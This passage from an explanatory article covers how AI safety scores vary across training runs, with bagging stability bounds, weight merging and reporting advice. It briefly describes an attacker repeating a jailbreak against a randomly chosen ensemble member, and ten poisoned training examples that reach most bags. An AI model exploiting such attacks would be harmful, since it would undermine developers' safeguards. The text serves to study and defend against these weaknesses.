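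But the variation between runs can change a lot with model size. In Jordan's fine-tuning experiments, the standard deviation was about ten times as large for the larger version of BERT as for the smaller. If a group had used the smaller version's variation to plan a study of the larger one, it would have done about a hundredth of the runs it needed. Schreiber and Goldstein found larger misalignment effects in larger models, which suggests that some behaviours may also be absent from small models.

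Repeated small runs are therefore better for detecting an unreliable method than for showing that a large run's result is reliable. If a safety gain disappears in three of ten small models, the developer has good reason to doubt that it would appear in another full run. A gain in all ten is encouraging, but a claim about the method at full size still depends on an untested extrapolation. An honest report would include the large model's score, the variation among the small models, and a statement that nobody has repeated the full run.

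### Averaging several models

A developer can also reduce the variation by combining several models. If the refusal rates of independently trained models have a standard deviation of 3.44 points, the average of ten such rates has a standard deviation of 3.44/√10, or about 1.1 points. Different seeds are enough to create useful variety. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that averaging language models' predictions gave most of its benefit when the models differed only in their initial weights or only in their data order.

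Bagging, which Breiman introduced in 1996, varies the training data as well. It draws many random subsets from one training set, trains a model on each and averages the models' outputs. Soloff and colleagues proved that bagging makes any training method stable on average, even an erratic one, if the models' outputs lie between 0 and 1, as the probability of refusing a request does.

To see why, take one training set and one request. Each bag leads to some probability of refusal, and the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 is at most 1/4. Removing a training example changes the overall average only if bags with the example give different results from bags without it. But the examples have to share the limited variance between bags, so only a few of them can have a large effect. If each bag contains a fraction p of the examples, the squared effects of removing each example in turn add up to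 at most about

p/(4(1 − p))

In Soloff and colleagues' terms, at most a fraction δ of the n examples can change the output by more than ε when removed, provided that

δε² ≥ p/(4(n − 1)(1 − p))

If each bag contains 10% of the data, the right-hand side is 1/(36(n − 1)). For 10,000 examples and ε = 0.05, δ is about 0.0011, so at most 11 examples can change the probability of refusing a given request by more than five percentage points. If each bag contains half the data, the limit is 100. They also proved that no bound of this kind could be much better without further assumptions about the method.

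This stability only loosely limits the spread across fresh training sets. The leave-one-out version of the Efron–Stein argument limits the variance to the sum of the squared effects, which is about 1/36 for 10% bags, so the standard deviation is at most 1/6, or 17 percentage points. Bags of 1% would lower the limit to 5 points, but models trained on so little data would probably be worse.

The theorem also assumes an unlimited number of bags. For a finite number, Soloff and colleagues' formula requires about 6,500 models to guarantee stability with ε and δ roughly twice as large as in the 10% example. Training that many models is infeasible for chatbots but feasible for deception probes, since each probe is a small logistic regression on activations that researchers have already computed.

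A developer with a few models could still average their refusal probabilities by picking one at random to answer each request. An attacker could exploit this by repeating a request. If one of ten models always complies with a certain jailbreak and the others never do, ten attempts have a 65% chance of reaching that model at least once.

The guarantee does not cover examples that an attacker designs. If each bag holds 10% of the training examples, one example appears in a tenth of the bags and can change the output by up to 10 points. Soloff and colleagues give a method for which one example does change the output that much. With ten malicious examples, about 65% of the bags would contain at least one.

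The guarantee also doesn't cover merged models, where a developer averages the weights instead of the outputs. Suppose a network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. It returns its input unchanged if both weights are 1, and also if both are −1. Averaging the weights of these two networks gives 0 and 0, so the merged network returns 0 for every input. Merging may work well for models fine-tuned from the same base, but the developer has to test the merged model as a new model.

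For some simple methods, researchers can verify stability without changing the method. *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026) calculates a range that each weight must stay within at each training step, whichever single training example is replaced. The paper applies this to small networks and to classifiers trained on top of language models, and uses the resulting guarantee to bound overfitting. The guarantee holds for one training set and fixed random choices, so it does not bound how far scores vary with new seeds.

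### What to report

Kirouane and Petrocheilos describe reruns of an unchanged recipe as a control condition, because the reruns show how much results differ when researchers have changed nothing of interest. The reruns are only informative if researchers choose them fairly. With a standard deviation of 3.44 points, the best of five runs is expected to score 4.0 points above the method's average. *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of agents in simulated mazes, prevented this kind of selection by using a written rule to fix all 30 training seeds before any run started.

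Otherwise careful reports can also omit runs. Yu and colleagues write that they reproduced MAGIC's published scores to within 0.75 points on every safety measure. But the two reruns in their seed comparison differ from the published WildJailbreak score by 1.4 and 1.7 points, which suggests that the comparison leaves out a further run.

A report on a training method should therefore include:

- **Each run's score**, for rival methods as well as the new one. Readers can then calculate the spread themselves and see whether a few runs behave differently from the rest.
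- **What changed between runs**: the pretraining seed, the training data, the post-training seed, or only the test prompts and sampled responses.
- **The worst run**, with its results on individual kinds of request, since a good average can hide one unsafe model.
- **Any runs discarded**, with the reason and the score if there is one, including runs that crashed or that the researchers used only to choose settings.
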